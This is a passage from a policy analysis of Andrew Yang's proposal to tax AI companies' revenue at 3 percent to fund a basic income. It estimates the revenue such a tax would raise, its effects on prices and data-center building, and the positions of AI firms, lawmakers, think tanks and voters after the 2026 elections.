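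Even a large trial measures only the effects of temporary payments. People who know that the payments will stop after three years have good reason to keep their jobs, and might not if the payments were permanent. In a negative income tax experiment in Seattle and Denver in the 1970s, families promised five years of support cut back on work more than those promised three. Longer-lasting payments could also encourage people to start a business or a degree, which few would do relying on a payment that is about to end.

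A national payment could also have effects that small trials can't show. Giving a thousand people more money doesn't change rents in Dallas, but giving it to a few million might, and landlords in places with little new building would then collect part of the payment. If everyone had a basic income, some employers would have to raise wages for unpleasant work. People might also find it more acceptable to live without a job, or easier to find company during the day. The participants also didn't have to pay for the trials, whereas a national payment comes with a tax that raises prices or lowers incomes for some people.

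The most important difference for Yang's proposal is the labor market. The Texans and Illinoisans who worked a little less could usually have found more work if they wanted it, but Yang expects that millions of experienced people won't be able to. A payment of $1,200 a month would replace only about a seventh of a $100,000 salary. Recipients would also have to trust Congress to keep paying, because someone deciding whether to give up on office work and open a bakery needs to know whether the money will still arrive in ten years.

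## How much the tax could raise

A 3 percent tax on OpenAI's and Anthropic's current sales would raise about $4 billion a year. Paying every American $1,200 a month would cost about $4.9 trillion a year, almost as much as the federal government collects in taxes.

### The formula

A tax raises an amount equal to its rate times its base:

R = t × B

R is a year's revenue from the tax, t is the rate, and B is the base, which for the tax Yang has endorsed is a year of AI sales. A payment costs N × P, where N is the number of people who receive it and P is what each person gets in a year. To cover the payment, the rate has to be:

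t = (N × P) ÷ B

A payment of $1,200 a month comes to $14,400 a year per person. Paying that to all 340 million Americans would cost $4.9 trillion a year, and paying it only to the roughly 270 million adults would cost $3.9 trillion.

### The size of the base

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. OpenAI's was $10 billion, nearly 50 percent more than in the second quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At that pace, the two companies' combined revenue would be $108 billion a year.

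More recent estimates are higher. Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, estimates that Anthropic was selling at a rate of $80 billion a year by the end of October. OpenAI ended November at a rate of $50 billion a year, about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent less than it had hoped for (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). The combined $130 billion is a generous figure, because OpenAI's number is partly a forecast of how much its customers will use.

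Adding the cloud companies' AI revenue to this total would count much of the money twice. When a customer buys Anthropic's models through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, Anthropic reports the whole sale as revenue, including the cloud company's share, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Suppose a customer pays $100, Amazon keeps $20, and Anthropic pays Amazon another $48 for computing. Adding the two companies' revenue would count the $100 sale as $168. OpenAI reports only its own share of some of these sales, according to *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, so its customers spend somewhat more than it reports as revenue.

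The cloud companies also sell their own AI, such as Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, often as part of a larger subscription. If those products and all other companies' AI came to another $130 billion, a 3 percent tax would raise $7.8 billion a year, or $23 for each American.

The tax base could also be much smaller than $130 billion. A tax on AI used in the United States would leave out sales to foreign customers. A tax on metered tokens might leave out subscriptions, which bring Anthropic less revenue than tokens do, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Exempting businesses, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend, would remove about half of OpenAI's revenue and probably most of Anthropic's. A 3 percent tax on the remaining $25 billion from OpenAI's consumers would raise $750 million.

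For now, spending on data centers is a larger base than AI sales. Yang refers to roughly $1 trillion for AI infrastructure, and Michel cites an optimistic forecast of $1.4 trillion in AI spending in 2027. Neither figure gives a separate amount for the United States. Even if all $1.4 trillion went to American projects, a 3 percent tax on it would raise $42 billion, or $124 per person, and revenue would fall when construction slowed. Michel notes that a 100 percent tax on that spending would not cover the federal deficit. Paying everyone $1,200 a month would require a 350 percent tax.

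### What the tax would pay for

The table applies three tax rates to $130 billion of AI sales. The third row assumes that AI companies pass the whole tax on to customers, and that customers cut their use by 2 percent of its original level for each 1 percent increase in price.

| | 3% tax | 10% tax | 30% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from current AI sales | $3.9 billion | $13 billion | $39 billion |
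| Revenue per American per year | $11 | $38 | $115 |
| Revenue if customers cut back | $3.8 billion | $11 billion | $8 billion |
| AI sales needed to pay everyone $1,200 a month | $163 trillion | $49 trillion | $16 trillion |
| AI sales needed to pay only adults | $130 trillion | $39 trillion | $13 trillion |

The American economy produces about $32 trillion a year. At Amodei's 3 percent rate, AI sales would have to be five times that amount to pay for Yang's $1,200 a month. At today's sales, even a 100 percent tax on AI companies' revenue would give each American only about $32 a month.

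In *Tax the Bots*, Yang wrote that a 3 percent tax "could raise billions very quickly." That was a slight exaggeration in March. Anthropic sold $4.7 billion of AI in the first quarter, and OpenAI sold about $6.7 billion in the second. At that combined pace, the tax would have raised $1.4 billion a year. Sales have almost tripled since then, so the tax would now raise $3.9 billion a year, and Yang's claim is correct. The money would also come quickly, as he wrote, because a tax on revenue doesn't depend on profit. But a year of the tax would fund his payment to everyone for only about seven hours.

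Companies that pay the tax would have less profit and so pay less in other taxes. Official estimates of excise taxes usually subtract between a fifth and a quarter to account for this, which would reduce the $3.9 billion to about $3 billion.

The investor Mark Cuban has suggested a tax on each token and expects it to raise about $10 billion a year at first, according to Digital Today. That is almost 8 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined sales, so raising that much would require a much higher rate than Amodei's, a broader base, or both. Cuban proposed using the money partly to reduce the federal debt, which is about $39 trillion. Ten billion dollars would reduce it by less than 0.03 percent.

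A few billion dollars could still pay for a useful program. If a public job like those in Representative Casar's bill cost $60,000 a year, including health coverage, $3.9 billion would pay for 65,000 of them. The same money would pay employers $5,000 per hire to take on 780,000 young people. Either program would be far too small for the 14 million office workers at the low end of Yang's forecast, but the hiring subsidy could help graduates now.

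Albrecht reports that Anton Korinek told the Wall Street Journal a compute tax would raise only "a little bit of money" and would not have a significant effect. The Tax Policy Center doubts that any AI tax, including taxes on tokens or windfall profits, would raise enough to change the path of the federal debt. It warns that a narrow tax could give voters the illusion that Congress had solved the problem.

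### When the tax shrinks its own base

In the example where customers cut back, a 30 percent tax raises less than a 10 percent tax. To keep $100 after a 30 percent tax, an AI company has to charge $143. Customers respond to that 43 percent increase by cutting their use by 86 percent, so the government collects 30 percent of much smaller sales. If customers cut their use by only 1 percent for each 1 percent increase in price, the 30 percent tax would raise $32 billion.

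Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. OpenAI cut prices aggressively before its revenue jumped in the third quarter, which suggests that customers are very sensitive to price. But it also released better models, which may explain part of the jump. At Anthropic, lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan, while total revenue grew by more than $5 billion. A tax on American AI could also have a larger effect than a general price increase, because some customers would switch to models they can run themselves without paying the tax.

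Albrecht objects to high rates mainly because doubling a tax rate roughly quadruples the waste. Under the assumptions in the table, a 10 percent tax would raise $11 billion but destroy about $1.6 billion of benefits by discouraging worthwhile uses of AI. A 30 percent tax would raise $8 billion and destroy $24 billion of benefits. These estimates don't count any gain from slowing automation while displaced workers find new jobs.

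A tax on data centers could discourage their construction, which would leave less to tax. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon has proposed taxing their revenue at a low single-digit rate. *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100* (Michel 2026) models a 3 percent tax on a $1 billion data center with $220 million in revenue and $33 million in profit. The tax takes $6.6 million, a fifth of the profit. In Santa Clara County, California, where other taxes already take 80 percent of the profit, the owner would have no profit left.

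Santa Clara is the most heavily taxed of the 12 places in the model. In Charlotte, North Carolina, total taxes would rise from 24 to 44 percent of profit. Michel assumes that the owner can't charge customers more and that the new tax doesn't reduce any other tax. Still, a tax that takes a fifth of profit is enough to stop some projects. If $1 trillion of data centers earned revenue at the same rate as the one in the model, the tax would raise $6.6 billion a year, or less if owners built fewer of them.

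### Topping up every adult to $35,000

Yang said on Prof G Markets that a negative income tax would cost in the middle hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Judging by official income data, topping up every adult's income to $35,000 would cost several times that.

The Census Bureau put median personal income at about $45,000 in 2024 among people with any income. That is consistent with roughly 90 million adults having some income but less than $35,000. If they average $18,000, they would need $17,000 each to reach that level, or $1.5 trillion in total. If another 20 million adults have no income of their own, they would need a further $700 billion.

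A rough estimate of the total cost is $2.2 trillion a year. Yang's figure would be too low even if the true cost were a third smaller. If 10 million people who earned $18,000 stopped working because their jobs no longer made them better off, the government would have to pay them another $180 billion.

Yang's figure makes more sense for a program based on household income and the poverty line. About 36 million Americans were officially poor in 2024. If lifting them out of poverty took an average of $6,000 each, the program would cost $216 billion. If payments fell by less than a dollar for each dollar earned, many households above the line would also receive them, which could push the total into the middle hundreds of billions. AI sales would have to reach $5 trillion for a 10 percent tax to raise $500 billion.

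### The cost of not taxing labor

Replacing taxes on labor would take about as much money as the universal payment. Individual income taxes raised $2.6 trillion in 2025, according to Angelo. The Congressional Budget Office expects payroll taxes to raise $1.8 trillion in 2026 and corporate taxes $404 billion, according to Bloomberg Government. Even doubling corporate tax revenue would replace less than a quarter of payroll tax revenue.

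| What "stop taxing labor" could mean | Revenue lost per year | AI sales needed at a 10% tax |
|---|---|---|
| No income tax for people earning $100,000 or less | $390 billion | $3.9 trillion |
| No payroll tax for employers | About $900 billion | $9 trillion |
| No payroll tax for employers or workers | $1.8 trillion | $18 trillion |
| No individual income tax | $2.6 trillion | $26 trillion |
| No payroll tax or individual income tax | $4.4 trillion | $44 trillion |

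The last two rows cover more than Yang's slogan requires, because the individual income tax also applies to dividends, capital gains and the profits of many businesses. Taxes on labor alone supply about three-quarters of federal revenue, or $3.9 trillion. If Congress gave up that revenue and also paid every American $1,200 a month, it would have to find $8.8 trillion a year elsewhere, more than a quarter of GDP.

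If Congress used all $3.9 billion from a 3 percent AI tax to cut employers' payroll tax, the rate would fall from 7.65 percent to about 7.62 percent. An employer would save $33 a year on a $100,000 salary, which would be unlikely to persuade anyone to hire a graduate.

### If AI takes over much of the economy's work

These numbers are based on AI sales in 2026, but Yang is planning for an economy in which AI does much of the work that people do now. Existing taxes would also raise less in that economy. Korinek and Lockwood warn that AI able to do virtually all economically valuable work could gradually erode labor income and human consumption, the two main things that governments tax. So even if Korinek is right that a compute tax would raise little today, governments may still need to tax AI later.

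For a 30 percent tax to pay everyone $1,200 a month, AI sales would have to grow about 125-fold, to $16 trillion, roughly what American employers now spend on all wages and benefits. Sales would reach that level in seven years if they doubled every year, or in a little over three if they kept growing by 47 percent a quarter, as Anthropic's did in the third quarter. But neither pace is a safe assumption, because Anthropic's growth had slowed from 144 percent the quarter before, and OpenAI's sales have recently stalled.

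The bigger difficulty is that companies replace workers with AI because it costs less. Suppose AI did all the paid work in the country for a tenth of what workers cost. AI companies would then collect $1.6 trillion a year, and a 30 percent tax would pay each American about $120 a month. Their sales would reach $16 trillion only if customers bought ten times as much work as workers now perform.

That could happen, because cheap AI would make it worthwhile to do many things that nobody would pay a person to do. Cheaper work would also lower prices, so people could live on a smaller payment. For a 10 percent tax to fund $100 a month for everyone, AI companies would need $4.1 trillion in sales, about 31 times what OpenAI and Anthropic sell now.

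But if competition keeps AI cheap, most of the gains will go to the companies that use it and their customers, and a tax on AI sales will miss them. A 3 percent tax would raise $1.5 million from a bank that spends $50 million on AI to save $1 billion in salaries. Taxing even a tenth of the bank's $950 million in net savings as profit, at the ordinary 21 percent rate, would raise about $20 million.

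The Tax Policy Center, which would rather tax all income from capital more heavily, cites a study by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner of how AI could affect the federal debt over three decades. The official forecast is that the debt will rise from 101 percent of the economy's yearly output to 175 percent by 2056. In the study's scenarios, AI lowers the 2056 figure by 39 to 49 percentage points, even without a new tax. The reduction is largest when workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to the wealthy, because the wealthy still pay some tax on those gains. If they paid ordinary income tax rates on the gains, the debt would end up below its current share of output.

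## Who supports taxing AI and who opposes it

In 2017, Bill Gates suggested taxing robots that take people's jobs, but the idea attracted little interest outside universities and think tanks until early 2026. PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026) reports that Anton Korinek, an economist who studies these taxes, told the Wall Street Journal in May that only very select circles had discussed a compute tax six months earlier. He said it had become "much more mainstream in the last three months."

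In the three months from early February, Yang forecast mass office layoffs and made his first call on CNBC to tax AI, and OpenAI released a policy paper that proposed shifting taxes from labor to capital. Senator Elizabeth Warren published her plan three weeks after the Journal's article, and by June President Trump was talking about AI companies giving money back to the public. Representative Greg Casar outlined his own tax in May and introduced a bill in August.

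Yang did a lot to publicize the idea. By his own account, his CNBC remarks went viral, and opponents treat him as the tax's most prominent advocate. Albrecht introduces it sarcastically with "Andrew Yang is pushing it, so you know it must be serious," and Michel puts him first on his list of offenders.

Congress would probably have taken up the idea of taxing AI without Yang, because the people building AI were themselves warning about its effect on jobs. Yang took the 3 percent rate from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the plans in Congress differ from his in what they would tax or how they would spend the money. The billionaires John Arnold and Mark Cuban had both proposed changes to how the country taxes labor, capital or AI, according to Fortune (2026). An aide to Ron Kincaid, a Senate candidate in Ohio, commented under Yang's post that Kincaid had been proposing an AI tax for months to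 pay for a form of basic income.

Yang may have influenced views on cash payments more than views on the tax. Scott Galloway told him on Prof G Markets that Yang's 2020 campaign had gotten people used to the idea of simply giving Americans money. But Galloway thinks a universal basic income can't pass, and would rather guarantee things like health care and child care.

### What the AI companies have endorsed

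OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published on April 6, suggested that governments raise more from capital through higher taxes on large capital gains, corporate income or "sustained AI-driven returns," as Fortune (2026) reported. The company also proposed a public wealth fund and a tax tied to automation, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Like Yang, it wanted lower taxes on wages, but it called its proposals "a starting point for discussion," according to another article in Fortune (2026).

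Most of these taxes would cost OpenAI little while it is losing money, but Amodei's 3 percent tax on revenue would have cost it about $300 million in the third quarter. The automation tax is closest to Yang's "tax the bots," but if employers that automate paid it, it would affect OpenAI mainly by reducing its sales.

PYMNTS reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told The Atlantic he no longer supports basic income as strongly as he once did. In June he met Senator Bernie Sanders and agreed that the public should have a stake in AI companies, according to Osmonbekov. Agreeing on that principle falls well short of endorsing the 50 percent tax, paid in stock, in Sanders's bill.

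Anthropic published its own proposals on June 10, along with an essay by Amodei. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) describes the plan's three scenarios, in which unemployment reaches 5 percent, 10 percent, or an unspecified "unprecedented" level. Anthropic lists basic income, public wealth funds and shared ownership as options for the third. In the essay, Amodei wrote that if AI lowered the demand for labor more permanently, the government could pay for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax.

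Anthropic's plan is more cautious than the token tax Amodei floated in 2025. The tax on AI companies is now one of two options, and it depends on economic damage that hasn't happened. Unemployment was 4.3 percent when Anthropic published the plan and has since fallen to 4.0 percent, one percentage point below the level in the plan's first scenario. Yang wants lawmakers to accept Amodei's original offer now.

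Anthropic also promised $200 million for research on AI and the economy and $150 million for a fellowship program. The $350 million total is less than the $510 million a 3 percent tax would have cost the company in the third quarter.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, has endorsed a "universal high income," according to the published summary of the Hard Fork episode with Yang. Endorsing such a payment doesn't commit xAI to funding it.

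| | Tax on AI | Tax on capital | Money for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Anthropic | 3% of revenue in 2025; "relevant companies" in 2026 | Capital gains, as an alternative | Basic income in the worst scenario |
| OpenAI | AI-driven returns and automation, as options | Capital gains and corporate income | Public wealth fund |
| Altman | No specific tax endorsed | No specific tax endorsed | Public stake in AI companies |
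| Musk | None endorsed | None endorsed | "Universal high income" |

Amodei is the only one of these executives who has named a rate for a tax on AI revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer when Fortune asked them in late summer whether they supported the AI taxes and public ownership plans before Congress.

### Whether the executives mean it

Galloway thinks executives ask for taxes and regulation to look good, then send lawyers to stop both. On Prof G Markets, he named Altman and Jeff Bezos as earlier examples. He said that waiting for Amodei to solve the problem would be hopeless and that no technology leader was ever going to tax himself.

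Yang agreed completely. He said executives could easily say "tax me" while "knowing full well it's not going to happen." He added that they could count on the industry's political money to block anything in Congress, and that they sometimes offered to be taxed and spent that money on the same day.

Yang attributed the executives' proposals to "enlightened self-interest." In his view, they had seen how unpopular they were, and attacks on Altman the week before had shown how dangerous that could become. Even rich people, he said, don't want armed guards around their children. He said some executives had given up on everyone else and were "heading to the bunker," while others saw that investing in the public would at least make people leave them alone.

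OpenAI's paper met similar suspicion when it came out. Critics called its ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism," according to Goldman (2026).

Yang's agreement with Galloway is in tension with his case for the tax, which relies on the fact that an AI company asked for it. The offer can still be useful if it is insincere, because Amodei would find it embarrassing to oppose a tax he had suggested. But legislators who believe Yang should expect the industry to oppose the tax, and they can't treat Amodei's remark as consent from OpenAI, Google or Meta. A company could show that its support is sincere by endorsing a bill that sets a rate.

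### Campaign money and the Bores race

Yang cited the campaign against Alex Bores as an example of the industry's spending. Bores, the New York state legislator with a plan for an AI dividend, was running in the June 23 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan.

Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that the political group Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against Bores. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the investor Marc Andreessen and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. But groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million supporting him, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, had pledged another $3.5 million.

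By mid-June, more AI money was helping Bores than hurting him. Yang was right in April that the industry was spending millions to stop Bores, but he described it as a single bloc. Galloway's charge also fits some companies better than others, because OpenAI's president was funding the campaign against a candidate who wanted to pay Americans a dividend from AI, while Anthropic's money was helping him.

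The fight was mostly about safety rules, though, not taxes. Bores had angered the industry with a state law regulating advanced AI. Leading the Future said it supported regulation but wanted Congress to lead. So the race is weak evidence of how either side would respond to a tax bill.

The day after the primary, *Ο πόλεμος μεσολάβησης των 27 εκατομμυρίων δολαρίων για τον Άλεξ Μπόρες*, on the Greek site hashmag.gr, described the race as a $27 million proxy war that had ended in a draw. The draw refers to the contest between donors and doesn't establish who won the nomination. The total is plausible, since the sums Brown and colleagues reported a week earlier already came to about $21 million.

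Yang's larger figure is harder to confirm. *Tax the Bots* gives no source for its statement that the AI lobby had "compiled $185 million." The Greek article calls Leading the Future a $100 million group. Adding the money spent or pledged for Bores brings the total to about $114 million, which leaves more than $70 million unexplained. Other companies and donors could account for the rest, so the figure may be right. Yang says this money makes lawmakers afraid of the industry, but if the figure includes groups like those that backed Bores, some of the money is supporting candidates who want to regulate AI companies.

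### Democrats

Nearly all the lawmakers who want to tax AI are Democrats. One exception is Sanders, an independent who votes with them. They agree that AI companies should pay more, but they want to spend the money on different things.

Casar and his co-sponsors Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee want the government to create public jobs. Jacobs argues that if people's work makes AI profitable, workers deserve "job security and a share of those profits." Senator Ron Wyden would use some of the revenue from his data center tax to help displaced workers. Sanders wants the public to own part of the AI companies. Warren presents her energy tax as part of a larger overhaul in which wealthy people and corporations would also pay more (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren for TIME*, 2026).

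None of these plans makes a monthly payment like Yang's its main purpose. Yang told the Journal that the revenue should go directly to ordinary people rather than into the general budget. Sanders's dividend comes closest to that. Most of the other plans would send the money through government programs, which Yang expects to work badly.

Academics Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) argue in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that a tax is the best way to make the public "a co-owner of AI." Their reasoning doesn't depend on Yang's forecast of job losses, since any public entitlement to a share of AI would exist even if the forecast is wrong.

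Several members of Congress are preparing for job losses without proposing a tax. A separate bill from Jacobs would require large employers and federal agencies to disclose AI-related layoffs. Foushee and Casar have asked for a government study of the jobs AI creates, eliminates or changes. These measures would help settle the argument between Yang and Galloway, and they may be easier to pass than a tax because they cost companies little.

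### Republicans and the White House

The "new cross-party consensus" for new taxes that Michel complains of barely exists in Congress. The Republican proposals that Osmonbekov describes would collect better data or subsidize training, and each also has Democratic sponsors. Senators Jim Banks and Jon Husted joined two Democrats on a bill to track layoffs caused by AI and study rapid retraining. Representative Mike Lawler and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer proposed a tax credit for companies that train workers to use AI, covering 30 percent of the cost, up to $2,500 per employee a year. The credit would lower taxes on companies adopting AI, which is the opposite of Yang's plan.

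Trump has come closer to Yang than most Republicans in Congress, at least in tone. On June 10, he told reporters he would soon meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public," which he said would make the public "very rich." He also predicted that the companies would agree to this and that it would make AI popular.

Michel counts this as support for an AI tax, but Trump was describing something companies would do willingly, which could mean a donation, a grant of shares or a negotiated payment. Companies could influence the size of any of these, whereas Congress would set the amount of a tax.

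Some members of the administration may agree with part of Yang's diagnosis. In an interview quoted by Michel, Scott Bessent said before he became Treasury secretary that since the 1980s capital had "gotten treated better to the detriment of labor." Bessent was not endorsing a tax on AI, and a politician could respond to the same problem by cutting taxes on wages.

### The think tanks

Organized opposition comes mainly from institutes that favor free markets or faster adoption of technology. The Cato Institute, the Reason Foundation, the Tax Foundation and ITIF have all published critiques. Writing for ITIF, Ostertag said a compute tax would do little to protect workers. *Elizabeth Warren's AI Tax Mistake* (2026), in the Manhattan Institute's City Journal, argues that the country should encourage the spread of AI instead of taxing the infrastructure that makes it useful.

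Much of this writing came out within weeks of the Journal's article, which suggests the institutes had begun to take the tax seriously. Reason Foundation says the kind of tax gaining attention is a tax on computing resources, which would be a major departure for American tax law. That criticism doesn't apply to the revenue tax Yang has endorsed, though many of the institutes' other objections do.

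Michel also rejects supporters' claim that workers are losing out to capital. He finds that workers' share of national income, after taxes and depreciation, has declined modestly and is now close to its average of 69 percent. This is good evidence against the claim that machines have already taken most of the gains. It is weaker evidence against Yang, who is mainly predicting what AI will do next, and Michel concedes that the future could be different.

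Opposition to Yang's tax also extends beyond the free-market institutes. The Tax Policy Center and some Brookings economists would rather reform existing taxes on capital. They would agree with Yang on what AI companies owe but oppose his preferred way of collecting it.

### What Americans think

Yang expects public anger to force Congress to act. In March he wrote that only 26 percent of Americans viewed AI favorably, a lower rating than Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had. He didn't name the pollster, describe the sample or give the question. A month later, on Prof G Markets, he gave 26 percent as the approval rating of the industry's leaders. That is a different claim, because people can like a chatbot and dislike the company that makes it.

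Yang's figure of 26 percent for favorable views of AI is plausible. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, 10 percent were more excited than concerned, and 38 percent felt both equally. Pew didn't ask for a favorable or unfavorable rating, so its results can't confirm Yang's figure. Even if the figure is right, the other 74 percent don't necessarily dislike AI, because many people have mixed feelings, as Pew found, or no opinion.

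In fall 2017, Gallup and Northeastern University asked about 3,300 adults whether they supported a universal basic income to help Americans who lose their jobs to AI. Opinion was almost evenly split, with 48 percent in favor. About four in five of those supporters thought companies that benefit from AI should pay higher taxes to fund it, while fewer than half were willing to pay higher taxes themselves.

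That result helps explain the appeal of Yang's slogan, since voters tend to prefer a tax that somebody else pays. But the pollsters asked only supporters of the payment about taxing companies, so those who wanted higher company taxes made up about 38 percent of everyone surveyed. Some opponents of basic income might also want to tax AI companies. The poll is nine years old and predates ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence of how people would view a 3 percent tax today. A useful new poll would include the rate, the purpose of the money, and the possibility of higher prices in its question.

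### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. They will have at least 260 of the 435 House seats, up from 214, and 54 Senate seats, plus the support of two independents.

From January, Democrats will therefore run the committees that write tax law. Casar will have to reintroduce his bill but should then be able to get a hearing. Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, is in line to lead it. Senate rules allow some tax bills to pass by a simple majority, so Democrats might not need Republican votes there.

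An AI tax would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. If everyone votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat and both independents supported the tax, they would be about 30 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate.

Not all Democrats support an AI tax. Casar had only a few cosponsors before the election, and winning a majority doesn't settle whether the party prefers his jobs program, Sanders's proposal involving shares or Warren's broader tax changes. The election makes hearings and votes much more likely and gives Democrats time to agree on a design before the 2028 presidential race. A tax could become law sooner only if Trump accepted it, perhaps as a version of the "giving back" he described in June.

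### Yang's own route

Yang has put his effort into electing independents, who he hopes will make Congress more rational. In April his main example was Seth Bodnar, who ran for the Senate in Montana. Yang said a candidate like Bodnar, a military veteran and former president of the University of Montana, could win the state where a Democrat couldn't. He noted that Jon Tester, the state's former Democratic senator, had endorsed Bodnar, and that Bodnar had raised more money in his first month than all the other candidates combined.

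Bodnar lost with 37.7 percent of the vote. The Republican, Kurt Alme, won with 48.2 percent, and the Democrat, Alani Bankhead, received 12.3 percent. Carter (2026), in *Kurt Alme wins Montana Senate election*, writes that Alme's victory became certain when neither Bodnar nor Bankhead would drop out.

The split certainly helped Alme, but Bodnar might still have lost if Bankhead had withdrawn. If all her voters had chosen between the other two, Bodnar would have needed more than 92 percent of them to win. Yang was right that an independent could come closer than a Democrat in Montana, but Bodnar lost by more than 10 points in an excellent year for Republicans' opponents.

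Yang recommended Bodnar on Prof G Markets as "sane, public-spirited" and patriotic, but said nothing about his views on taxing AI, so a win for Bodnar would not necessarily have added a vote for the tax.

When Yang founded the Forward Party in 2021, its platform included a universal basic income. The party dropped its policy platform the next year when it merged with two other groups, so its candidates are free to oppose an AI tax. It now concentrates on changing how elections work, through measures such as open primaries and ranked-choice voting.

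The party also has little power. It had about 6,000 registered voters in July 2026. In this year's elections, its candidates for mayor and village trustee in New Paltz, New York, won unopposed. Emily Buss, its state senator in Utah, narrowly lost her seat with 49.2 percent of the vote. In Colorado, its candidate for the US Senate received 2.6 percent.

Changing the voting system might help the tax pass if it gives independents a better chance and makes legislators less afraid of a well-funded industry. That would take many years, and Yang expects millions of office workers to lose their jobs by August 2027. To pass the tax sooner, he needs the Democrats, the party he left, who will control Congress from January.

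Running for president again would give Yang a larger platform, a possibility he discussed in VladTV's *Andrew Yang on Possibly Running for President in 2028* in June. But when Galloway asked him in April which presidential candidates excited him, he named nobody and agreed that some governors were in the "sweet spot." He said governors have run a state and can distance themselves from Washington. Yang has never held elected office, so by that standard he would do better to persuade a governor to adopt his tax than to run on it himself.
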